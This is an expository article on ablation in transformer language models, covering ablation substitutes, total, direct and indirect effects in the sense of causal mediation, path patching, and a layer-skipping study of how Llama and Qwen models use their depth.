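# Measuring how earlier transformer components affect later ones by ablation

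## Transformer components and what it means to ablate one

To ablate part of a trained neural network, a researcher replaces that part's output with some other value, runs the network again, and looks at what changed. Many ablation studies of transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, look only at the model's final output, but ablation can also show whether one part of a model affects a later part. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a particular part of layer 5 in a 32-layer language model affects a part of layer 12. They can run a sentence through the model and save the layer 12 part's activation, meaning the numbers it computes, then run the same sentence with the layer 5 part ablated and compare the two activations. What this comparison measures depends on which parts the researcher picks, what they replace the original output with, and how the rest of the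 model responds.

### The layers of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, following Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Current models mostly normalise the stream before each computation, a design known as pre-normalisation, and Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one such layer in four steps:

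$$
\begin{aligned}
a_l &= \text{SelfAttention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)) \\
\hat{h}_l &= h_l + a_l \\
m_l &= \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)) \\
h_{l+1} &= \hat{h}_l + m_l
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream at all token positions as it enters layer $l$. The attention sublayer takes a normalised copy of the stream as input, and the model adds the sublayer's output, $a_l$, to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network) does the same with the updated stream, and its output is $m_l$. Researchers say that a component reads from the stream when it takes the stream as input, and writes to the stream when the model adds the component's output to it. The *contribution* of a layer is the vector it adds, $a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$, and the contributions of its two sublayers are $a_l$ and $m_l$.

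Some models don't follow this order. In the Pythia family, attention and MLP run in parallel, so both read the stream as it stood at the start of the layer (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). An attention head in such a model cannot affect the MLP of its own layer, though it can in the four-step version above. Anyone listing which components could affect which has to check this first.

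The Norm step matters more than its small place in the equations suggests. The common variant is RMSNorm, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write as

$$
\text{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}
$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $G$ is a learned scale for each coordinate. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. The number $\sigma(z)$ is the *normalisation denominator*. Every coordinate goes into it, so removing one component's output generally rescales, if only slightly, everything else that the next sublayer receives.

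### Heads, neurons and features

A *component* is any part of the model whose output a researcher can change separately. Components vary greatly in size. The examples in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) include a single neuron, a direction in activation space, a token embedding, an attention head and a whole layer.

An attention sublayer consists of several *attention heads* working in parallel. For each token position, a head multiplies the normalised stream by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation in full. With $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ for the query at position $i$ and the key and value at position $j$, it comes to

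$$
A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j W_O
$$

where $d_h$ is the width of the head and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the result back to the width of the stream. The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one for each position $i$. Together they form the *attention pattern*. Queries and keys settle how much each earlier position counts, and values settle what the head copies from there, so a change upstream can alter a head's output by either path.

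In its simplest form, the MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each number just after the nonlinearity is a *neuron* activation. Because the last step is linear, the MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron, each a fixed vector scaled by that neuron's activation. This makes it easy to remove a single neuron without changing the other terms.

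Neurons are hard to interpret, however, because many are *polysemantic*, meaning they activate on inputs with nothing evident in common. One proposed reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them. Studying larger units does not help, since whole heads and MLP blocks play many unrelated roles across different texts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers have therefore trained auxiliary models to break activations down into *features*. Only a few features are active on any one token, and each often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

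Two kinds of auxiliary model come up repeatedly. A *sparse autoencoder* takes an activation vector, encodes it as a much longer list of mostly zero feature activations, and reconstructs the same vector from that list. A *transcoder* has the same architecture, but it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues define it as

$$
z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}
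$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. They train it to keep the squared prediction error small while penalising the sum of the feature activations $z$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines how active feature $i$ is on a given input, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the output. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and adds to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

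A learned feature is part of the auxiliary model, so to ablate one, a researcher has to make a corresponding change in the transformer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to do this for an ordinary transcoder. The researcher changes the feature activations from $z$ to $z'$, computes $\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$, and adds $\Delta$ to the output of the real MLP. Setting feature $i$ to zero therefore subtracts its decoder vector times its activation from that output. The rest of the output stays the same, including whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

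That failure can be large. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their biggest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of their test prompts, which were prompts the original model got right but without great confidence. Subtracting a feature still intervenes on the real model, but it is less certain that the feature is a unit of the model's own computation.

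### How an earlier component reaches a later one

Since every sublayer adds its output to the stream, the stream at any depth is a plain sum. Counting layers from 0, the input to layer 12 is

$$
h_{12} = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{11} (a_l + m_l)
$$

Layer 5's contribution is one of the terms in the sum that layer 12 receives. It gets there without being relayed by layers 6 to 11, and it remains in the sum even if one of those layers adds an opposing vector that cancels it. Layers 6 to 11 also receive it, and their own contributions may change as a result. Layer 5 can therefore affect layer 12 both directly and through the layers between them, and the same holds for any earlier and later component at the same token position.

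An earlier component can reach a later one without affecting it. A neuron in layer 12, for example, depends on the normalised stream only through its dot product with one learned weight vector. After accounting for the learned scales in the Norm step, a contribution orthogonal to that vector can change the neuron only through the Norm's denominator or the layers in between. There is some evidence that models use this selectivity. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 paper on communication between layers, traced one mechanism in two language models and found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them.

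Movement between token positions is more restricted, because in the equations above only the sum over $j$ in the attention head combines vectors from different positions. The Norm step and the MLP process each position separately. *Some intuitions about transformers* (Arora, 2022) explains that MLPs still depend on context, but only on what attention heads in the layers below have already brought to their position. The sum stops at $j = i$, so no information moves from a later token to an earlier one.

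Take the MLP of layer 5 at the third token as the *source*, the component that the researcher ablates, and consider various *targets*, the later components whose activation they read:

- The layer 12 MLP at the third token receives the source's output through the residual stream.
- A layer 12 attention head at the ninth token can also receive it without help, because the head computes keys and values from the stream at the third position.
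- The layer 12 MLP at the ninth token can respond only if some head in layers 6 to 12 has carried a trace of the source across.
- Nothing at the second token can respond, at any depth.

### Ablating the source

To ablate a component is to overwrite its output with a value meant to remove the information it carries about the current input. Four substitutes are in common use or recently proposed:

- *Zero ablation* puts in a vector of zeros.
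- *Mean ablation* puts in the component's average output over a dataset.
- *Resample ablation* puts in the output that the component has on another input, drawn at random.
- *Optimal ablation*, which Li and Janson introduced, puts in a constant fitted so that the ablated model's expected loss is as low as possible.

Zero ablation of a whole layer amounts to skipping it, but an activation of zero has no special meaning inside the model, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) prefers the mean for this reason. Mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the dataset and keep what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every sentence in the dataset is a question, and the layer 5 component helps to represent that fact, replacing its output with the mean preserves that information. An ablation result is always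 relative to the substitute, and the choice of substitute can change the measured effect a good deal. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), published studies often leave this choice implicit.

### Measuring the change in the target

The measurement itself is short. The researcher runs the model on an input $x$ without touching anything (the *clean run*) and records the target's activation $T(x)$. They run it again on the same input with the source $S$ overwritten by a substitute $\tilde{s}$ (the *ablated run*), and subtract:

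$$
\Delta T = T\big(x \mid \text{do}(S = \tilde{s})\big) - T(x)
$$

The "do" notation comes from the study of causality and means that the researcher sets $S$ directly, overriding the value the earlier parts of the model would have given it. $\Delta T$ is one number per token position if the target is a neuron or a feature, but a vector if the target is a head or a layer, in which case the researcher has to choose how to summarise it.

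The input determines every activation in the model, so apart from rounding error, any difference between the clean and ablated runs comes from the intervention. Components that are not downstream of the source must keep their clean values exactly, which provides a test of the code. Resample ablation introduces randomness through the choice of the other input. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between them, though the average was well behaved.

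Ablating layer 5 usually shifts layer 12's activations at least slightly, because changing the normalisation denominators is enough to do so. Measuring the size of the shift and the route it took is therefore more informative than asking only whether layer 5 affects layer 12. If the ablated run recomputes everything after the source, $\Delta T$ measures the total effect, which combines all the routes. Holding the components between the source and the target at their clean values isolates the direct effect.

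A change in the model's output doesn't show that an ablation affected the target. The output depends on the final residual stream, which contains every component's contribution as a term, so a component can matter a great deal for the prediction even if no later component uses it. Csordás and colleagues found roughly this in Llama 3.1 70B on grade-school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed the contributions of later layers rather little, yet the second-half layers were about as important for the predictions as the early ones.

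Ablation can also cause a large change inside the model but only a small one in its output. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer that strongly favoured the model's top prediction. A later attention layer then increased its own support for the same token, partly compensating for the ablation. The change in output alone would therefore understate both the ablated layer's role and its influence on the later one. Most other attention layers seemed hardly to respond, but the researchers measured each layer's output only by its effect on that token's score, so these layers may still have changed in directions that don't affect the score.

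## Total, direct and indirect effects on a later component

An ablation cannot change layers before the source, and layers after the target cannot affect the target. The researcher still has to choose which components between the source and the target recompute their outputs after the ablation and which are held at their clean values. Causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through intermediate variables, defines the main options.

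### Formal definitions

The definitions come from epidemiology. Suppose someone quits smoking, their risk of a heart attack falls, and a researcher wants to know how much of the fall is not due to a change in blood pressure. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland proposed in 1992 to compare the risk with and without quitting while holding blood pressure at the value it would have had if the person had kept smoking. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl renamed their quantity the natural direct effect and extended the approach to effects along any chosen set of paths.

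For a transformer, let $s$ be the source's clean output and $\tilde{s}$ the substitute. The *mediators* are all the components through which the source could reach the target. Write $m(s)$ for their outputs when they respond normally to $s$, and $T(s, m)$ for the target's activation when the source outputs $s$ and the mediators output $m$. With the model's input the same throughout, the three effects are

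$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Total effect} &= T(\tilde{s},\, m(\tilde{s})) - T(s,\, m(s)) \\
\text{Direct effect} &= T(\tilde{s},\, m(s)) - T(s,\, m(s)) \\
\text{Indirect effect} &= T(s,\, m(\tilde{s})) - T(s,\, m(s))
\end{aligned}
$$

The total effect is the $\Delta T$ of an ordinary ablated run. The direct effect is the $\Delta T$ when the target receives the substitute but the mediators keep their clean outputs. The indirect effect is the $\Delta T$ when the target receives the source's original output but the mediators have their outputs from the ablated run.

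Holding components fixed cannot isolate the indirect effect, because the direct route contains no component to hold. For this reason, the indirect effect seemed to have no operational meaning until Pearl defined it. In a transformer, the residual stream makes it easy to measure. To measure the indirect effect, *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) ablates an attention head at its usual place, lets the rest of the model respond, and swaps the head's original output back into the stream at the very end. To measure the direct effect, it leaves the head intact and swaps in the ablated output at the end. Researchers can measure effects on a later component by making the same swaps in the stream that component reads.

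The choice of effect can change what a component seems to do. Gould and colleagues studied a head in Pythia-1.4B that helps the model continue "Monday" with "Tuesday", and they categorized the texts in which removing the head raised the model's loss. Under mean ablation, texts whose correct continuation was the next item in a sequence accounted for 38.2% of the increase when measured by direct effect, 27% by total effect, and only 6.5% by indirect effect. Texts whose correct continuation was a later item other than the next one accounted for more of the indirect effect, at 12%.

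McGrath and colleagues adapted all three definitions to language models. They point out that a network is in some ways easy to analyze causally, since researchers know every parameter and can intervene as often as they like. Pearl's direct effect for one patient requires the same person's response both with and without treatment, which researchers can rarely observe, but they can run a model on the same prompt again.

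Their outcome was the score of the model's top prediction. If the outcome is a later activation instead, the algebra is the same, but different sources can have a direct effect. A source at an earlier token position can affect a later attention head directly, even though it can affect the final prediction only indirectly.

### A worked example

Imagine a model whose residual stream is a single number. The embedding puts in 1 and the source adds 2. A mediator then reads the sum, 3, and adds minus half of it, which is −1.5. The target reads the result, 1.5. Zero-ablating the source gives these values:

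| Run | Source | Mediator | Target | Target with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Source zeroed, mediator recomputed | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Source zeroed, mediator held at its clean value | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Source clean, mediator from the ablated run | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Without the ReLU, the total effect is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, the direct effect is −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0, and the indirect effect is 2.5 − 1.5 = +1.0. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. The total effect is half as large as the direct effect because the mediator cancels half of the source's output, and ablating the source also removes that cancellation.

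If the target applies a ReLU, the total effect is still −1.0 and the indirect effect is still +1.0, but the direct effect shrinks to −1.5 because the target can't fall below zero. The direct and indirect effects now sum to −0.5, which no longer equals the total effect.

Pearl proved that, even in such cases, the total effect of going from clean to ablated equals the direct effect of that change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from ablated to clean. Here, keeping the source at 0 and returning the mediator from −0.5 to −1.5 lowers the target from 0.5 to 0, so the reverse indirect effect is −0.5. Subtracting this from the direct effect of −1.5 gives the total effect, −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0.

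Some papers, such as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), calculate the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total. In the ReLU example, subtraction gives +0.5, while Pearl's definition gives +1.0. Both values are valid, because subtraction measures the mediator's response with the source absent and Pearl's definition measures it with the source present.

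Pearl derives the plain sum for linear models, but it only requires the target to add up what it receives from the source and the mediators, which can themselves be nonlinear. The residual stream entering layer 12 meets this condition exactly. With that target, the direct effect of a source at the same token position is $\tilde{s} - s$. The indirect effect is the summed change in all the other contributions. If the target is a neuron after its nonlinearity, or the output of a head or an MLP, the direct and indirect effects generally won't add up to the total effect.

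The direct effect also depends on the value at which the researcher holds the mediators. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. If aspirin is held at the patient's untreated level, which is none, the drug's direct effect is zero. If the patient gets aspirin both with and without the drug, the drug has an effect. Pearl calls this a *controlled* direct effect, because the experimenter picks the level. In the ReLU example, holding the mediator at 0 instead of −1.5 changes the direct effect from −1.5 to −2.0. A researcher who zeroes the layers between source and target in both runs therefore measures a controlled direct effect, not the direct effect defined above.

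The indirect effect has a similar problem. McGrath and colleagues' formula takes the mediators' values from an alternative prompt, where they may differ for reasons unrelated to the source. Suppose that on this prompt the embedding is 3 and the source outputs 0. The mediator then outputs −1.5, the same as its clean value, so the formula gives an indirect effect of zero, whereas zeroing only the source on the original prompt gave +1.0.

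A researcher cannot tell how a mediator works from the total, direct and indirect effects alone. McGrath and colleagues describe two toy models in which the output is $y = x + f$, and $x$ normally equals some input $u$. In the first, erasure, $f$ is always $-x$, so $y$ is always 0. In the second, self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. In both models, setting $x$ to 0 has a direct effect of $-u$, an indirect effect of $+u$ and a total effect of 0. To tell them apart, a researcher has to look at the clean run, where $f$ is $-u$ under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

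### Path patching

Path patching is the standard way to isolate one route. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022, to test whether one attention head, the *sender*, affected the query, key or value inputs of later heads, the *receivers*. With an activation as the outcome, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Choose a replacement for the sender's output, usually its output on a second, altered prompt.
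3. Go back to the clean prompt, substitute the replacement, and hold every component between the sender and the receiver at its saved value.
4. Compute the receiver's activation from the input it now gets, and subtract its clean activation.

The result is the sender's direct effect on the receiver. Step 3 changes the stream by exactly $\tilde{s} - s$, so the researcher can also add that vector to the saved stream and recompute only the receiver. To study the model's output, the researcher runs the model once more with the receiver set to its new activation and recomputes everything after it.

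Measuring the direct effect as defined here requires holding the MLPs fixed as well as the attention heads. If a researcher holds the heads but lets the MLPs recompute, the measurement also includes every route that passes through MLPs alone.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the computation so that each path has its own copy of the input. The same trick works for the source in the example above. The source's output enters the target's formula twice, once directly and once through the mediator, so it can have two copies:

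$$
T(s_1, s_2) = 1 + s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + s_2)
$$

Setting only $s_1$ to zero gives the direct effect, −2.0. Setting only $s_2$ to zero gives the indirect effect, +1.0. Setting both to zero gives the total effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their version is a deterministic case of Pearl's path-specific effect, in which chosen paths transmit the change and all others carry their reference values.

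The number of routes grows quickly. Add a second mediator that also reads the stream and adds minus half of what it finds. The clean target is then 0.75, and zeroing the source can reach it in four ways:

| Route | Change in the target |
|---|---|
| Directly | −2.0 |
| Through the first mediator only | +1.0 |
| Through the second mediator only | +1.0 |
| Through the first, then the second | −0.5 |

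The total effect is −0.5. Holding only the first mediator fixed blocks the two routes through it and leaves −1.0, which is neither the direct effect nor the total effect. Six layers lie between layer 5 and layer 12, so even if we treat each layer as one component at a single token position, there are $2^6 = 64$ routes, only one of which is direct.

Most path patching studies work backwards from the output. The researcher starts with the model's output scores as the receiver and every attention head as a possible sender. The heads that have an effect become the next receivers, and the process repeats towards the input. *APP* (2025) automates this search and speeds it up by pruning heads whose effects are not far enough from the average, with a stricter threshold for senders further from the receiver. A circuit found this way is therefore biased towards nearby connections, and a missing long-range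 link is weak evidence that the direct effect is zero.

Testing every connection separately scales poorly with model size, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, observe. The common substitute is edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. For a single-number target, the estimated direct effect is

$$
\widehat{\text{DE}} = (\tilde{s} - s) \cdot \frac{\partial T}{\partial r}
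$$

where $r$ is the target's input and the researcher takes the gradient on the clean run. According to Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, two forward passes and one backward pass suffice to score every connection for a given outcome. The price is a linear approximation. In the ReLU example the clean gradient is 1, so the estimate is −2.0, while the true direct effect is −1.5.

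Both approaches remain in use. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) lists path patching alongside edge attribution patching and ACDC, an algorithm that searches a model's computational graph using intervention tests. The Python library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of every active learned transcoder feature on every other feature and on the output scores. Researchers can also use it to set features to new values and rerun the model to check the result.

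### What each design leaves out

Many experiments fall somewhere between recomputing everything and holding everything. The main designs are:

| What the researcher holds at clean values | What the change in the target estimates | Routes left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; all later parts recompute | Total effect | None |
| Every component between source and target | Direct effect | Every route through another component |
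| Attention patterns; the rest recomputes | Effect with each head's reading weights fixed | Routes on which the source changes how much a head reads from each position |
| Normalisation denominators; the rest recomputes | Effect without rescaling | Routes on which the source changes a denominator and so rescales other contributions |
| Layers up to a chosen point; later layers recompute | Direct effect plus routes through the later layers alone | Every route through a clamped layer |

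The second design leaves one thing open. The target's own Norm step still responds to the ablation, because the target's input has changed. McGrath and colleagues freeze this denominator too when they compute direct effects on the output, which makes the calculation linear. The equivalent for a neuron with input weights $w$, measured before its nonlinearity and for a source at the same position, is

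$$
\text{DE} = \frac{(\tilde{s} - s)\,G}{\sigma}\cdot w
$$

with $\sigma$ at its clean value and $G$ the learned scales of the Norm step.

In work on features, "direct effect" usually has a broader meaning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* freezes attention patterns and denominators but lets a feature's output pass through attention heads on its way to another feature. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish a residual-direct part, which stays in the residual stream, from an attention-direct part, which frozen heads move between positions. Both parts count towards the strength of the connection between two features, and only paths through other features count as indirect. The attention-direct part would be indirect by McGrath and colleagues' definition, since a head mediates it.

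With those quantities and the MLP outputs frozen, a source feature has an exactly linear effect on the target feature's value before the threshold is applied. The connection strength is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, so zeroing the source subtracts that amount from the target's pre-threshold value. The change can be smaller after the threshold, for the same reason that −2.0 became −1.5 in the ReLU example.

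Comparing a frozen run with an unfrozen one shows how much the frozen route matters. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) replaces the attention patterns of every head, from the layer of the intervention onwards, with those of the unmodified run. It counts the part of the effect that disappears as due to the attention weights. Like the indirect effect obtained by subtraction, this part is a remainder and can include interactions between the attention patterns and the routes that stayed open.

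Freezing denominators can increase or reduce a measured effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that when an ablation shrinks the stream, the denominator shrinks too, which amplifies what remains. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) zeroes four selected coordinates of the input to certain attention layers, with and without freezing the denominator there. In a 340-million-parameter model, average accuracy on four tasks fell from 28.91% to 4.49% under ordinary zeroing, but only to 15.23% with the denominator frozen. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, freezing the denominator instead gave lower accuracy than ordinary zeroing on three of the four tasks, including one where accuracy was 10.94% with freezing and 16.41% without.

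That experiment froze denominators only at the points of the edit, and later layers normalised as usual. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead froze the denominator of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small, so the two experiments leave out different routes. The paper also reports a check that suits any freezing experiment. Inserting the saved values into an otherwise unmodified run reproduced the original output scores to within 0.001.

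"Total effect" is similarly ambiguous. Pearl defines a path-specific effect as the total effect in a modified model where the excluded connections carry fixed values. A researcher who freezes the attention patterns and lets everything else recompute can therefore correctly call the result a total effect in the frozen model, although it is only the effect along some of the paths in the original model. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues change a feature and read later features, they keep all attention patterns at their clean values, and constrained patching also clamps MLP outputs over a range of layers. The result omits any influence the changed feature has on where later heads attend, though it looks like a total effect because the later features respond to a rerun of the model.

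The word "indirect" also causes confusion because the same change can be an indirect effect of one cause and a total effect of another. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes an experiment that inserts an attention head's average output from intact prompts into a run on a scrambled prompt, lets the rest of the model respond, and measures the change in the probability of the right answer. The paper calls this change the head's causal indirect effect, whereas McGrath and colleagues would call it a total effect. The change is an indirect effect of the prompt, with the head as the mediator, but a total effect of the head's own output, because everything after the head was free to respond.

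## Skipping a layer and measuring the change in every later layer

A researcher can measure effects between layers across a whole model by ablating one layer at a time and comparing every later layer with a clean run. Csordás and colleagues did this to find out whether deep language models use their later layers to build on what earlier layers computed. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, whose 80 layers form 3,160 pairs of an earlier and a later layer.

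### The basic procedure

They saved the residual stream entering every layer in the clean run. In the ablated run, they handed the stream that enters layer $s$ straight to layer $s+1$ and let all later layers recompute. With $c_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$ for the clean contribution of layer $l$, and $\bar{c}_l$ for its contribution in the ablated run, the measured effect at each token position is

$$
E(s,l) = \frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert_2}{\lVert c_l \rVert_2}, \qquad l > s
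$$

The result is 0 if layer $l$ adds exactly what it added before the ablation, and 1 if the change has the same length as the clean contribution. The numerator is the size of the total effect of zero-ablating layer $s$.

The target here is a layer's contribution, not the stream. The stream changes even if no later layer responds, because the skipped layer's own contribution is missing from it:

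$$
\bar{h}_l - h_l = -c_s + \sum_{k=s+1}^{l-1} (\bar{c}_k - c_k)
$$

Comparing contributions measures only what layer $l$ itself does differently. If the researchers had compared streams instead, the term $-c_s$ would have made every layer seem to affect every later one.

The prompts were ten random examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Earlier studies had found that language models tolerate skipped or reordered layers on most tasks but much less so on maths, so maths prompts were likely to reveal layers that depend on each other. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues kept the largest value over all token positions and prompts, because a model might use some of its later layers only rarely. A single token can therefore make two layers look strongly connected. They plotted the results as heat maps with a scale from 0 to 1, so values above 1 look the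 same as 1. They also measured the change in the output as the Euclidean distance between the clean and ablated next-token probabilities.

### Skipping a layer only at earlier tokens

Suppose a problem says that Ana buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives 5 pens away. If layer 30 computes the 12 at an early token and the model subtracts 5 from it at a later token, then skipping layer 30 at the early token should change what later layers do at the later token. The second version of the experiment tests for this kind of reuse. The researchers pick a random position in the text, skip layer $s$ only up to that position, and measure the change in later layers only after it.

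Only attention moves information between positions, so any effect on later tokens has to pass through an attention head in layers $s+1$ to $l$. Layer $s$ still runs at the later tokens. Its input is unchanged at every position, so its contribution at those tokens keeps its clean value, including anything its own heads read from earlier tokens. The experiment therefore tests whether later tokens use what layer $s$ wrote at earlier tokens, and it can miss a layer that mainly moves information from earlier tokens to later ones.

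### Removing a layer's contribution from one later input

Csordás and colleagues isolated the direct effect of one whole layer on a later one by removing the earlier layer's contribution from the later layer's input and recomputing that layer, without passing the change on to any others. They call the result a local effect.

Layer $l$ runs as usual on the altered input, so its normalisation denominators and attention patterns change with the removal. Its MLP's output changes both because the skipped layer's contribution is missing and because the attention sublayer just before it has a new output. A researcher who treated the two sublayers as separate components would count the change that comes through attention as an indirect effect.

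The local effect can be larger than the effect of skipping the layer. For example, in the earlier toy model, where the stream is a single number, the embedding puts in 1, layer A adds 2, and layers B and C then each subtract half of the stream they receive.

| Run | Layer B adds | Layer C adds | Relative change in B | Relative change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1.5 | −0.75 | – | – |
| Layer A skipped, later layers recomputed | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
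| Layer A's contribution removed from one input only | −0.5 | +0.25 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

When layer A is missing from the whole run, layer B subtracts less, which partly makes up for the loss before the stream reaches layer C. The local experiment keeps layer B's clean contribution, so layer C receives a more unusual input and changes more. The two experiments give the same result for layer B because no layer lies between A and B.

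The preprint's formula for the altered input, $\bar{h}_l := h_l - h_s$, is inconsistent with its text, which describes removing a layer's contribution. In the paper's notation, $h_s$ is the entire stream entering layer $s$, so the formula would delete the embedding and everything earlier layers had added, but keep layer $s$'s contribution. In the toy model, layer B would then receive 3 − 1 = 2 and add −1, a relative change of 0.33, and the two experiments would no longer agree for neighbouring layers. Subtracting $c_s = h_{s+1} - h_s$ instead fits the text and restores the agreement. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines its version of the experiment this way. Anyone who repeats the local experiment can test their code on neighbouring layers, where it should give the same values as an ordinary skip.

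### Results in Llama and Qwen models

In Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half affected the contributions of later layers much less than those in the first half did. At later tokens they had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers mattered as much as the early layers for the output overall, but much less for predictions at later tokens alone.

The local heat maps showed which layers build directly on each other, and these were not always close together. When the researchers looked only at effects on later tokens, a few layer pairs stood out. They compare these pairs to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Induction heads need at least two layers because a head in an earlier layer must first record the preceding token at each position.

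The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 behaved the same way, as did the instruction-tuned 70B model. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, the contrast between the halves was weaker but still visible. In the published version of the paper, Csordás and colleagues extended the analysis to the OLMo 2 models and kept their overall conclusion.

Qwen 3 32B was different. Its late layers also had little effect on later tokens, but skipping an early layer had little effect on them either until about layer 40 of 64, where almost all the earlier layers began to matter. The local heat map suggests that one layer takes in the contributions of many earlier layers at once and moves them to later tokens. A layer in this model can therefore have little effect on the next twenty or thirty layers and still supply something the model uses afterwards.

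### Whether late layers work independently

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second-half layers refine the prediction for the current token, mostly independently of one another. They support this with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. These intermediate predictions started to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth where layers stopped affecting later tokens.

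A simpler explanation for the low values in the second half may be that skipping a late layer disturbs the residual stream less than skipping an early one. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's contribution relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle. Later layers could therefore change less even if they are just as sensitive to a disturbance of a given size.

Another experiment in the same paper makes this explanation unlikely for effects on later tokens. The researchers replaced the entire stream at one token with an average over many tokens and examples, then measured how much the probabilities for the answer changed. On an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and replacing a token's stream after that made little difference. The results were less clear for a question that required two linked facts, though there was again no sign that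 the second half of the model did useful computation. Replacing a whole stream is a large change at any depth, so the size of individual contributions cannot explain why it had so little effect. However, the evidence comes from a few prompts and concerns only how earlier tokens affect later ones, not whether late layers depend on each other at the same token.

A small total effect at the same token may also be the sum of two larger effects that cancel, as in the toy model. The local experiment can check for this because it keeps the layers in between from responding. If late layers also changed little in that experiment, cancellation could not explain the small effect. Several late layers might also supply similar information. Removing any one of them would then do little harm, even if later layers relied on that information.

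Running layers in parallel is a more direct test of independence. *Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* pairs consecutive layers and computes both at once, so the second layer no longer receives what the first one adds, but all layers after the pair still receive both contributions. Without retraining, this made Llama 2 7B 1.19 times as fast and lowered its average accuracy on benchmarks by 1.5%. For those tasks, the second layer in each pair evidently did not depend much on the first layer's output. The result does not extend to layers further apart, and accuracy can stay the same even when the second layer's activation changes substantially.

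A further claim is that models do not use more of their depth for harder problems. To test it, Csordás and colleagues condensed each heat map for later tokens into a *depth score*,

$$
d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}
$$

where $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on all the layers after it. The score is a weighted average of layer numbers, and it rises when deeper layers have more influence. They computed it on the MATH dataset, which grades its problems by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, whose questions require chaining a known number of facts. With 20 examples at each level, they found no increase in the score for harder problems or longer chains.

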